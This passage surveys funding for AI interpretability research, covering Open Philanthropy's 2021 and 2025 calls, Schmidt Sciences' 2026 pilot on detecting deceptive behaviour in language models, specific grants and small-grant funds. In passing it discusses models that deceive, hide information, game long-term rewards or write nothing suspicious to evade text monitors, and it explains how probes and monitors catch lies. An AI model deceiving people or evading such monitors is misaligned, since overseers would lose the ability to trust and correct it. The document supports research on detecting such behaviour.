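The most detailed public response came a week later from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), he agreed with almost everything in the call and wanted to go further in the same direction. He cautioned that he was not an expert on interpretability.

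Christiano disagreed with Olah mainly about scale. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in proposals for larger models, while Christiano thought that researchers should mostly ignore scalability until they had understood some small pieces really well. In his view, the field had almost no good explanations, so it made little sense to worry that they would be slow to produce. If people did learn to explain small pieces, he expected that they could automate the steps efficiently enough for the largest models. He said he would change his mind if researchers came to understand many small circuits well, but each new one was as hard as the last and no general lessons emerged.

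Christiano's favorite evidence was an experiment on the curve detectors. The Circuits researchers switched off a set of these neurons, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 3.3%. They then substituted a version they had written by hand, which recovered half the lost accuracy. He thought this was the right kind of test because someone who understands a part should be able to replace it.

But Christiano was unsure how much the result meant. The sample was small enough that noise could explain some of it. Switching neurons off might also be unusually destructive, in which case even a crude replacement that got a few average values right could undo half the damage. The handwritten version also ignored color, an obvious flaw the researchers hadn't yet fixed. Christiano therefore suggested a starter project of improving the handwritten curve detectors until they worked at least as well as the originals.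 This is harder than finding something new, as Olah advised, and Christiano worried that other people wouldn't appreciate it. Both suggestions involved studying circuits, but they would have led newcomers to produce rather different work.

He disagreed more clearly about polysemanticity. He expected the neurons of powerful systems to be so polysemantic that the word would hardly apply, much as nobody asks what a single transistor in a computer means. Researchers could still try to write an algorithm they understood that performed as well as the network, even if no individual neuron could be explained simply. He conceded that his intuition had a poor record here, since he would also have expected existing vision models to be messier than the Circuits researchers found.

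Other reactions were mild. One commenter on the post questioned Olah's remark that larger models often become better at a task suddenly, and asked for examples beyond a few from GPT-3. Other readers supplied some. When Open Philanthropy circulated the draft, another reader asked whether there would be money for safety research that doesn't depend on deep learning. No one in either discussion seems to have raised the more basic objection that a funder might do better to define interpretability by the problems it solves than by a method. This may be because Alignment Forum readers already liked Circuits.

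### The awards of April 2022

Open Philanthropy announced the awards as a single sum with a list of names, and later revised both. The earliest version, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), lists a total of $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy raised the total to $15,700,072 in March 2024. A Good Ventures page with the same title (2022) lists the current total as $16,604,737 and dates the latest change to May 2025.

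That page lists 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability. David Bau at Northeastern, Ruth Fong at Princeton and Surya Ganguli at Stanford were in the United States. Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia and Roger Grosse at Toronto were in Canada, and Yonatan Belinkov was at the Technion in Israel.

Interpretability's six recipients made up a quarter of the list, compared with eight for truthful and honest AI and seven for human feedback. Open Philanthropy published no individual amounts, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much the six received. At the average of about $692,000 per named recipient, they would have received about $4.2 million in total. That is more than the $3.3 million in grants whose stated purpose mentions interpretability, and the two sums together would total about $7.5 million.

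The revisions also affect who appears to have won. In the 2022 version, the group with Bau, Belilovsky, Fong and Grosse also included Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, but not Ganguli or Belinkov. Open Philanthropy has since removed MacDiarmid and Wang, as well as Gabriel Recchia and James Payor from other groups, without giving a reason. All four were listed without an institution, and everyone still listed has one, so the current list makes the call look more academic than it was.

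Wang no longer appears on the current list, which could matter for judging the call. A Kevin Ro Wang was the first author of a 2022 paper that traced the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify which of two people in a sentence should receive something. Few papers of that year match Olah's description better. If this is the same person, the list omits one of the call's best fits.

The March 2024 and May 2025 versions differ by one name, Belinkov's, and by $904,665. So his grant was probably about that size, unless Open Philanthropy also changed someone else's amount.

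### What the recipients did with the money

Papers from at least three of the six recipients' groups acknowledge money from Open Philanthropy. They range from work close to Olah's definition to work clearly outside it.

Grosse's group is the furthest from the call's definition. Juhan Bae, who worked with Grosse, had funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures for *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). The acknowledgment doesn't identify the grant, so it may not be the 2022 award. The paper is about which training examples made a network behave as it does, which researchers often study with influence functions. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues define these as the shift in the trained parameters if one example counted slightly more. Training chooses the parameters θ* that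 minimize the average loss over N examples. Adding a small weight ε to the loss on example z moves θ* at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*), where ∇L is the slope of the loss on that example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Setting ε to −1/N estimates the effect of deleting the example.

Suppose a model is a single number θ fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(θ − z)². The best fit is the mean, 3. For the example 6, the slope is −3 and H is 1, so the influence is 3. The estimated effect of deleting that example is 3 × (−⅓) = −1, which would move the fit to 2. Refitting without it actually gives 1.5. The estimated shift is in the right direction but too small, because it extrapolates from a tiny change to a complete deletion.

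The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which neural networks often haven't done. Grosse's group therefore divided the training run into segments and approximated the effect of an example within each. To test the method, they took 100 test examples that a network classified correctly, removed the training examples that seemed most responsible, and retrained the network. Removing the examples their method chose caused more errors than removing those chosen by rival methods, particularly when the original training had stopped early or had several stages.

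This research is useful, but it doesn't meet Olah's first requirement, because it connects behavior to training data without explaining the parameters. It also continues an existing line of research. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), which Grosse wrote with Bae, Ng and others, examined influence functions and appeared five months after the awards. The approximation that makes H manageable builds on work Grosse published with James Martens in 2015. If the 2022 award paid for this, Open Philanthropy backed a capable researcher without holding him to the six conditions.

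Bau's case is closer and better documented. In February 2022, after the application deadline but two months before the awards, Meng, Bau and colleagues, including Belinkov, posted *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They intervened on a language model's activity to find where it recalls a fact, and traced this to particular layers as the model processes the subject's name. They then changed the weights in those layers. In one test, they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then described Curie as a physician in other contexts, while its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. They listed funding from DARPA, Israeli sources and the laboratories where Bau had trained.

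*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* followed in October 2022, from a team that again included Bau and Belinkov. This time they had an "AI Alignment grant" from Open Philanthropy. The earlier method worked well for about ten edits but was deteriorating by 32. After inserting 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the new method scored 85.8 out of 100, compared with 50.3 for the old one. The score combines how often the edit works, how often it survives rephrasing, and how well the model preserves similar facts about other subjects. The new method did some damage on the last measure, which fell from 83.5 before editing to 73.7.

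Much of this work fits the call's definition, since how language models store facts was one of Olah's five priority questions and the team changed the parameters of widely used models. It fits the ban on prior assumptions less well. The researchers decided beforehand that a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and their method doesn't cover spatial, mathematical or procedural knowledge. A successful edit also doesn't explain the algorithm that the rest of the network uses to turn a stored fact into a sentence.

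The grant probably helped the team extend its method faster. It is less likely to have changed the team's topic, since the same people had published on it before receiving the money. A later paper from Bau's lab, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), is about how a model represents a task it infers from examples in its prompt, a topic that was also on Olah's list. The paper's acknowledgments also mention Open Philanthropy, but the money may have come from a later grant to the lab.

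Belinkov is the best candidate for a change of direction. He was well known for work on what neural networks represent internally, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites his research on what translation models learn about word structure. Much of the work in this tradition used probes. By March 2024 he was working on circuits with Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), with support from an Open Philanthropy alignment grant and two Israeli funders. OpenAI paid part of Hanna's support. Testing every connection separately takes too long in a large language model, so researchers use approximations to find circuits. The team wanted a faster method, and asked whether the circuits it found still do the same job when everything outside them is disabled. This comes close to Olah's request for methods that scale, although a researcher still has to choose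 a task first, so the search can't find algorithms for tasks nobody thought to examine.

Belinkov, a professor known for his work on representations, had started to move toward circuits before he received a circuits grant from Open Philanthropy. He co-wrote a 2020 study that intervened on individual neurons to find the ones behind gender bias, and then the fact-editing paper of February 2022. By 2024, many more people were working on circuits, and he could have joined them without a grant. His later circuits work is consistent with the grant influencing his agenda, but at most Open Philanthropy seems to have sped up a change that was already under way.

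Belilovsky's group also published on circuits. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) examines how deliberately manipulating a model affects the visualizations of its features and the circuits researchers infer. This tests the Circuits project's tools rather than applying them to a new part of a network. Olah's warning about descriptions that no longer reflect the model is an obvious reason for such a test. It is unclear whether the grant led the group to the topic.

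Open Philanthropy's choice of researchers explains the papers by Bau, Belinkov and Grosse better than the wording of its conditions does. It chose established researchers, who mostly continued in directions they had already taken. The wording may still have had an effect earlier, by discouraging people whose work plainly didn't fit or by prompting others to write proposals they would not otherwise have considered. Finding out would require the rejected applications and, ideally, some account of what those applicants did next.

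## What the calls of 2025 and 2026 asked for

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The call had 21 topics, about a third of them on interpretability. Olah had defined the field in 2021 as reverse engineering, but Open Philanthropy would now fund almost any method that used a model's internals. It had also become stricter about how researchers tested practical methods. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences opened a smaller call with similar tests and the single goal of catching and correcting deceptive behavior in language models.

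### Stars and daggers

According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing bills to a new research organization. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and staff expected to answer within two weeks. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply. It might ask them to connect their project to its worries about AI, a lighter demand than the essay on human survival in the 2021 draft form.

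Open Philanthropy put a star next to eight topics that it was especially eager to fund, and a dagger next to three for which it set a high bar. It advised applicants choosing between topics to avoid those with daggers and ideally pick one with a star. Six of the starred topics were about how models misbehave and how to stop them. Of the seven topics under "model transparency", only practical applications of white-box techniques had a star. Probes for monitoring, new ways of finding features, small "toy" networks, benchmarks for interpretability, and models that do more of their reasoning in readable text had no mark.

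The other starred topic that depends on internals was estimating the probability of rare misbehavior. If a model does something terrible once in every billion requests, a developer who tests a million random requests has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a popular product might quickly receive a billion. Researchers hope to estimate such small probabilities from patterns in the network's activity, without waiting for the bad output to occur. This would not require understanding the network in the way Olah wanted. Open Philanthropy especially recommended the topic to people with a strong theoretical background.

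Open Philanthropy marked more transparent architectures with a dagger, which meant a high bar for proposals. Researchers design these networks from the start to be easier to understand, for example by preventing superposition. *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy's detailed guide for applicants, says the bar was high because the idea had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and because the staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Open Philanthropy reports that it had earlier recommended $100,000 to FAR AI for Alex Tamkin to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, and the 2025 guide cites work by Tamkin and others as an example of the approach.

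Anyone who still applied under this topic had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open model, and to check that it was easier to interpret. Olah's exception for specially designed networks had required them to perform as well as ordinary ones, but the 2025 call did not. The 2025 rule was therefore formally looser, but the dagger probably discouraged more people than the old rule did.

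Open Philanthropy's admission about its expertise is unusually frank. It also told applicants that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to identify the most important research. This matters for the research agenda because a good idea could do badly if nobody on a small staff knew enough to judge it.

The team's grantmaker for interpretability was Jake Mendel, who joined from Apollo Research in late 2024. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), he writes that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls, pitching research agendas to promising people and steering applicants toward more ambitious plans. A colleague replied that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague didn't know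 those areas nearly as well. The colleague also wrote that Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

This is a colleague's praise in a recruitment thread, so it needs some discounting, but it is also an insider's direct claim that one hire affected the research agenda. The guide is consistent with that claim, since it cites Mendel's own writing on the geometry of features among its reasons for doubting that sparse autoencoders are good enough. Expert grantmakers naturally draw on what they know, and a different expert might have had different doubts. A critic in the same thread thought that most of the team lacked a deep technical understanding of the hardest alignment problems, and that hiring one person who had it would change much of the grantmaking. The critic and the colleague disagreed about how well the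 team was doing, but both thought that what it funded depended heavily on whom it hired.

### Comparing white-box methods with prompting

Open Philanthropy wrote that people had found few cases in which interpretability methods outperform black-box ones. It therefore required applicants on the starred topic to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for their task.

The guide's example is an experiment by Durmus and colleagues, who tried to reduce a model's bias by steering it with SAE features. Steering worked no better than prompt engineering, which means wording the model's instructions carefully. A prompt takes only a sentence or two to write, but steering requires training an SAE, finding a feature that corresponds to bias, and working out how far to turn it up or down without damaging the model's other answers. If the results are equally good, a developer has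 little reason to use steering. Without the comparison, a researcher could truthfully report that steering had reduced bias, and readers might think they had a valuable new tool.

A fair comparison also requires both methods to have the same resources. Open Philanthropy wanted proposals to state an objective and the data and model access that researchers could use. For a probe that detects bad behavior, the right baseline depends on how many labeled examples are available. If a researcher has thousands, the baseline is the model itself after *fine-tuning* (further training on those examples) to classify them. If labels are scarce, the baseline may be a model that is only prompted to classify them. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it isn't black-box in the strictest sense, but Open Philanthropy counted it as black-box because it doesn't require understanding the weights.

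Applicants had to make the comparison, but a white-box method could lose and still be worth funding. The guide cites Wu and Hilton, who compared two ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs. *Importance sampling* tests more of the inputs likely to cause the output, then corrects for this oversampling. *Activation extrapolation* models the network's activity and extrapolates to unobserved cases. Importance sampling, which the guide classes as black-box, did better, but Open Philanthropy was more excited about activation extrapolation because it might still work on behavior too rare for importance sampling to find.

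A weaker method can also help in combination with a stronger one. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text catches 80 lies out of 100, and a probe catches only 60. If the probe's misses are independent of the text monitor's, it will catch 12 of the 20 lies the text monitor missed, for a total of 92. If the probe catches only obvious lies that the text monitor also catches, the total stays at 80. Two monitors also raise more false alarms than one, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller. Open Philanthropy allowed for such combinations in its section on probes, accepting probes that perform worse than the baseline on their own but improve on it when the two are used together.

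It expected many of the applied goals to be beyond current techniques, which often inaccurately describe what the model is doing, and it invited research into why those techniques fail. It also suggested looking for situations where steering might work where prompting fails, such as when a model keeps concealing information after being explicitly told to be honest.

### Beyond small improvements to sparse autoencoders

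Open Philanthropy required proposals on finding features to state which limitation of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related methods they would address. It called SAEs a significant breakthrough but said they had several persistent problems. Their reconstruction errors seemed to matter and weren't going away, and the features they learned were often too specific or still mixed different things.

Open Philanthropy preferred proposals that departed substantially from existing techniques, because it wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape". It noted that many people were already working on modified SAEs. Thoughtful modifications were still eligible, but a proposal to change one term in the training objective for a small gain on a standard metric would probably lose to one for a well-motivated new method.

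Two of the projects Open Philanthropy suggested concerned assumptions behind SAEs. The first assumption is that few features are active at once, but a network presumably always represents a word's position in the text, so a method that rewards sparsity may handle that feature badly. The second is that each feature is a direction. A network might instead represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in which case an SAE could produce seven separate entries and hide the circle. A third suggestion was to decompose the network's weights instead of its activity. This would bring researchers closer to Olah's first condition, that research should explain a network's parameters.

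A powerful enough probe can find almost anything, which makes looking for more complicated features risky. Open Philanthropy therefore suggested training the same probe on shuffled labels as a control. If the probe is 95% accurate on the real labels and 60% on the shuffled ones, the network probably contains the information. If it reaches 90% on the shuffled labels, the probe is mostly memorizing.

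Open Philanthropy also offered to fund basic research that would reverse engineer small networks completely, much as researchers had done with the one that learned modular addition. It set no black-box baseline for this work. It wanted a wider range of solved examples so that the field wouldn't draw too many lessons from one network and others like it. Olah's original program was therefore still part of the 2025 call, though as one unstarred topic among many.

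### Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot

Schmidt Sciences was more selective. Its 2026 pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years and capped overhead at 10%. Universities, nonprofits and national laboratories worldwide could apply until May 26. Schmidt Sciences might put much more money into the field if the pilot produced signs of real progress, so even researchers who did not need a grant that year had reason to care about its rules.

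The pilot aimed to detect deceptive behavior in language models and to steer models away from it. Schmidt Sciences defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true, or as the best action. Its examples include misplaced confidence, selective omission, tampering with evidence and agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, so a researcher who studies flattery could qualify as easily as one who studies scheming.

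The definition makes testing difficult because researchers must know what the model internally represents before they can say that it lied. If they use a probe to label the lies and then test the same probe on those labels, it will score well whatever it measures. They need labels from an independent source, such as a model deliberately trained to lie about facts it otherwise states correctly. Schmidt Sciences planned a contest within its interpretability program that would address this problem by having red teams compete against blue teams, who would have to uncover deceptive behavior without knowing beforehand what it was.

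Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform baselines that have no access to a model's weights. For steering, it was especially interested in methods that also beat ordinary fine-tuning. This standard is higher than Open Philanthropy's, because a comparison alone would not meet it. But Schmidt Sciences also wanted negative results showing where black-box fine-tuning consistently beats steering based on interpretability. A team could therefore propose to test whether steering beats fine-tuning, and either result would be of interest to the funder.

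Schmidt Sciences excluded research on SAE objectives unless the researchers evaluated the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded capability elicitation (getting a model to show its best performance), adversarial robustness and general-purpose auditing, unless the project explicitly assessed its consequences for deception. Open Philanthropy had listed capability elicitation and the search for inputs that trigger bad behavior among its favorite uses of white-box methods, so a project it favored might be ineligible for Schmidt Sciences funding. Schmidt Sciences and Olah disagreed even more about probes. Schmidt Sciences called supervised probing the best current method for detecting deception, while Olah's conditions would have excluded a project that went no further than a probe.

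A second Schmidt call, on the science of trustworthy AI, was open at the same time. Schmidt Sciences (2026) offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, and preferred collaborations between several laboratories. It listed common failings in proposals, including vague methods, tests with no credible argument that they measure the right thing, and no explanation of what anyone would learn if the project failed. Interpretability was only part of this call. In the accompanying agenda, it asked when interventions on features or circuits work better than ordinary training on behavior, and how internal representations of beliefs and goals emerge. Someone with a basic question about representations had a better chance of funding here than in the pilot.

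Schmidt Sciences had funded little interpretability research before. Its earlier $10 million program supported 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Judging by the titles listed in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, only a few involved work on model internals. One used mechanistic interpretability to detect whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data. Most of the others concerned agents, benchmarks, attacks and the safety of systems with many interacting models. The same page lists 20 projects from a later round on inference-time compute, the computing a model does while it answers, and several of those examine whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. The awards could be fairly small. Aylin Caliskan, for example, received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning in language models, according to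 the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

### One proposal under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher proposes a new training objective for SAEs that lowers their reconstruction error. The usual penalty on the size of active entries also makes them too small. If a single feature has true strength a and the SAE has already learned its direction, training chooses the entry f that minimizes (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This gives f = a − λ/2. If λ is 1 and a is 3, the entry is 2.5 and the squared error is 0.25.

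The researcher replaces the penalty with a fixed one of 0.25 for each active entry, whatever its size. The best choice is now to activate the entry when a² is greater than 0.25, that is, when a is greater than 0.5, and to set f equal to a. The entry is now 3 and the error is zero, so reconstruction has improved. But the old entry also came on when a was greater than 0.5, so the new one comes on for the same texts and ranks them in the same order. If the entry represents lying, a lie detector built on it will catch the same lies as before.

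In a full SAE, the new objective would also change which directions the network learns. The researcher would have to test whether this improves or worsens detection. The three sets of rules differ mostly in whether they require that test.

| | Olah's conditions (2021) | Open Philanthropy (2025) | Schmidt Sciences pilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the topic fit? | Yes, as a way to undo superposition | Yes, because reconstruction error is a known limitation of SAEs | Only with a test on deceptive behavior |
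| Is lower reconstruction error enough? | Perhaps, if the plan leads on to circuits | Weak on its own; results on standard SAE benchmarks would help | No |
| Must it face a black-box rival? | No | Only as an application or a monitoring probe | Yes |
| Does it matter that the change is small? | No rule against it | Yes, it lowers the priority | No rule against it |
| Likely treatment as written | Eligible and fairly attractive | Eligible but a low priority | Out of scope |

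The 2021 column is hypothetical, since the proposal assumes a line of language-model research that hardly existed then. An SAE analyzes a network's activity but doesn't explain its weights, so the researcher would have had to promise to trace circuits using the features it found. Olah would probably have liked the rest of the proposal, because the method works on standard networks, needs no labels and could find features that nobody expected.

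The same researcher would do better with a more unusual idea in 2025, but could keep the same idea in 2026 if they also built one deception monitor from the old SAE and one from the new, and compared both with a model that only reads the conversation. The rule affects the research agenda if the researcher does more than add a paragraph about deception to the application, for example by designing a different SAE to catch lies or by giving up on SAEs because the test goes badly.

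### Should funders insist on a black-box baseline?

Interpretability results are easy to overrate. A researcher finds an entry that seems to stand for honesty, turns it up, and the model's answers become more honest. The effect is striking, but a sentence in the prompt might have done as much. Researchers may be reluctant to compare the two, because a paper whose method loses to a prompt is less impressive. If funders require the comparison from everyone, careful researchers are not at a disadvantage. The comparisons also help funders decide what to support next. If steering loses in every setting people care about, a funder can move the money elsewhere or ask why.

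Practical tests may also improve the basic methods. Open Philanthropy described applied work as a good way to iterate toward more useful white-box tools. For example, an SAE with low reconstruction error may still miss the information a monitor needs, and researchers may not notice until they try to build the monitor.

The case against the condition is that some understanding has no immediate use. When researchers worked out how a small network does modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock, the result had no practical use and gave them nothing to compare with prompting. Open Philanthropy nevertheless credits that work with leading to a good deal of follow-up research and providing a test bed for other techniques. The Schmidt pilot would have had to reject that work. The condition also favors methods that already work fairly well, such as probes, over ones that might work much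 better in ten years.

The baseline may also be misleading. Today's models usually respond to a request for honesty, and a monitor that reads their text can catch many of their lies. A more capable deceptive model might write nothing suspicious. White-box methods would be most valuable in that situation, but it is the hardest one to include in a test today. This is a serious argument, but it could defend almost any failed method. Anyone who relies on it ought at least to say under which conditions the method would outperform the baseline, and then try to create those conditions in a small experiment. Open Philanthropy's suggestion about models that keep concealing things is a reasonable place to start.

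A similar disagreement came up when Open Philanthropy posted its guide on the Alignment Forum, though this one was about training methods that keep models from gaming long-term rewards. One commenter argued, with low confidence, that AI companies will adopt a safety technique anyway if it makes their models more useful, and will ignore one that doesn't if there is only weak evidence that it reduces risk. Another commenter, who had worked on such a method, replied that it would go badly if companies first tried it when they urgently needed it, and much better if people had practiced beforehand.

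If the first argument holds for interpretability, a white-box tool that already beats prompting has little need for philanthropic money, because companies would pay to develop it. That money would do more good on tools that still lose to prompting but have a credible reason to win later. A rule that methods must beat the baseline now would exclude those tools. Funders could still support them under the weaker rule, which only requires researchers to run the comparison and report it.

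Open Philanthropy's version therefore seems better as a general policy. It applied mainly to practical claims, exempted toy models and the search for features, and did not require methods to outperform alternatives. Schmidt Sciences' stricter version is easier to defend for one pilot than for the whole field. Basic work has other funding. George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation awarded Ziyu Yao $674,100 over five years for new methods of understanding the internal mechanisms of language models. But if several large funders copied the Schmidt rule, a few grants of this size, about $135,000 a year each, wouldn't make up for the lost funding.

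### Awards so far

The grants that would show how strictly the funders applied their rules are hard to identify. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the grants most likely to have come from its 2025 call don't mention the call. They can't be identified from total spending either. Mendel reports that the technical team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for more than $140 million in 2025, well above the $40 million planned for the call, and some of this money went to renewing grants to organizations the team already knew or helping them expand.

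The timing of a grant to the University of California, Berkeley fits these calls. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025) dates it to June 2025 and lists $499,597 over three years. Emma Pierson, who leads the work, had earlier used SAEs to find what in a text predicts an outcome, such as which parts of a Yelp review go with a high rating. A language model then turned each finding into a hypothesis people could test, such as that praise for quick service goes with more stars. The grant pays Pierson to look for properties of prompts that cause AI models to give harmful responses. It also allows technical upgrades, including newer varieties of SAE.

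So Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund improvements to SAEs in 2025, at least when they served a concrete purpose. Pierson's project uses the SAE to analyze prompts, and it is closer to the starred topics on harmful responses than to a search for better features. The wording of the call may explain this, or Pierson may simply have wanted to extend an existing paper in a way that Open Philanthropy liked.

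Other grant descriptions give less detail. Good Ventures describes a $743,500 gift to Stanford only as support for interpretability research under Christopher Potts. Open Philanthropy lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, and conditions about baselines for a single project have little bearing on an operating grant.

Two awards that universities reported in early 2026 went to research on deception and oversight. The University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) describes a $270,000 grant from Coefficient Giving to Wiegreffe, who co-wrote *Mechanistic?*. Wiegreffe's team will limit how much of a model's written reasoning a supervisor can see, on increasingly hard problems, to find when supervision starts to fail. They will also try disabling some of the model's internal pathways so that it has to reason in writing.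 Much of this is black-box research, although Wiegreffe is known for interpretability, and it is close to the starred topic on hidden messages in written reasoning. The grant would clearly have affected the research agenda if Wiegreffe had planned to study circuits instead, but nothing public suggests that.

Shi Feng received $820,000 from Coefficient Giving, and further money from Schmidt Sciences, to study when and how models learn to mislead the people supervising them, according to George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026). The two funders chose the same researcher and problem, so in this case having two sources of money did not give the field two different agendas.

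The awards from Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot are overdue. In late November, the news on its home page included 28 new AI2050 fellows and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but nothing from the pilot. Until Schmidt Sciences names the winners, outsiders cannot tell whether it held applicants to the baseline rule or, like Open Philanthropy after the 2021 call, mostly chose good researchers and let them continue their work.

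The Alignment Project is the largest of the newer calls open to universities for interpretability research, though it covers alignment in general. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since announced its first 60 grantees. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic are among the backers, and OpenAI has contributed £5.6 million.

Coefficient Giving has become less reliant on calls. A recruitment post from the spring of 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says the organization's AI teams now put more effort into identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping to set up a new organization. They closed one call, apparently not one on interpretability, to free up staff for this. The technical team has not abandoned calls, however. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship with the team, lists writing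 a section of a future call as a possible task. This usually involves a long literature review and many conversations with outside researchers. A trainee may therefore help write the next set of conditions for interpretability funding.

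## Small grants to individuals, and money for tools and compute

Funders usually choose small grants based on the person, rather than starting with a topic as they do in calls for proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund's regrantors have paid people to work on interpretability for a few months at a time, often before they had a job in the field. The sums are tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's, but some recipients used them to build tools that many other researchers now rely on.

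### How a small grant works

At the Long-Term Future Fund, anyone could apply at any time, and one fund manager investigated each application. The managers then scored it, and the fund supported proposals whose average score was high enough, according to a former fund member's comment on the launch of regranting at Manifund. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000 each. Bergal and colleagues report a median response time of 29 days. The managers accepted half of the applications that passed a first screening.

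The investigating manager also set the amount, which two senior colleagues reviewed. For newcomers, managers often started from about 70% of what the person could earn doing similar work in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 a year might receive $52,500 for six months. Applicants had to show they had the necessary skills, but an unusually good application could substitute for credentials.

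At least ten of the fund's grants from this period have interpretability in their stated purpose, not counting Alexander Turner's stipend. They total about $416,000, nearly half of it for one new organization, and the median grant is about $21,000. One paid $11,300 for computing, and another paid $4,300 for two researchers to attend a program on mechanistic interpretability at Redwood Research. Adding all ten would raise the strictest count of interpretability funding from $3.3 million to about $3.7 million.

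The managers sometimes funded people they thought well of despite doubts about the research itself. This gave the fund a lot of control over who chose the topics, but little over the topics themselves. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's grants, disagreed strongly with the direction of most of Turner's work but thought these were probably among the fund's best grants of recent years, because Turner kept finding more than Habryka had expected. Another manager, Thomas Larsen, recommended $167,480 for four people to extend a method for finding a "truth" direction in a model's activity. He doubted that it would lead to a full solution, but the team had strong references.

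Regranting involves even fewer people. Manifund began in 2023 with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, mostly from one anonymous donor. A regrantor can approve a grant alone, and Manifund expected this to take less than two weeks after a first conversation. It looked for projects that needed between $1,000 and $200,000. Manifund's staff check that each grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission, while the regrantor judges the research and publishes their reasons for the grant.

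Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of opportunities the professional has never heard of. The former Long-Term Future Fund member preferred to average several people's votes and thought he made better grants in a team. A lone regrantor can also have a conflict of interest. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, describes one who gave $250,000 to a project at the organization he ran. Richardson, who works at Manifund, thought the money was reasonably spent but that a donor who wanted to support the organization could have given to it directly.

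### The higher bar, and the fund's closure

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did a charitable fund that had distributed about $100 million through regrantors. Because there was less money for this kind of work, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of that year. Bergal and colleagues calculate that the higher standards would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, assuming the managers' scores meant the same thing before and after the change.

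By mid-2023 the fund was also delaying roughly the lowest-rated 40% of grants that met its new funding threshold. It had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending. If the 2022 grantees had faced both restrictions, only around 43% of them would have received money without delay.

This is close to a natural experiment. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff were presumably similar, so comparing what they did over the next few years would be good evidence about whether small grants change what people study. No one, including the fund, seems to have published such a comparison.

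In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it. In *Closing the LTFF*, one manager writes that other funders now make many similar grants and that the managers have better uses for their time. According to the manager, some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had also created the most legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. The manager had begun to avoid proposals that would cause trouble, so the charity's legal risk had some influence on what the fund supported, apart from anyone's opinion of the research.

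The old managers were to oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The rest became a seed grant of about $1 million for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds says will aim to accept applications at all times and publish quarterly reports on its grants. Someone with a small, early idea can therefore still apply without an introduction, but the people running the new fund have a much shorter record than the old managers.

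### Neel Nanda and Jessica Rumbelow

Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research, a grant of a size and kind that the Long-Term Future Fund often made. Nanda had already co-written a 2021 paper on circuits in transformers with Anthropic researchers, and the grant gave him time to continue working on the subject outside a company.

As an independent researcher, Nanda led the reverse engineering of the modular addition network and wrote TransformerLens, a free library for examining language models. It is unclear how much of this the $70,000 paid for. He then joined Google DeepMind, where he led a mechanistic interpretability team, and he has since mentored many newcomers and directed grants as a Manifund regrantor. If he had gone straight to another company, he might well have done similar research, but perhaps with less of it in public. The grant plausibly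 gave other people more to use and learn from, though this effect is hard to quantify.

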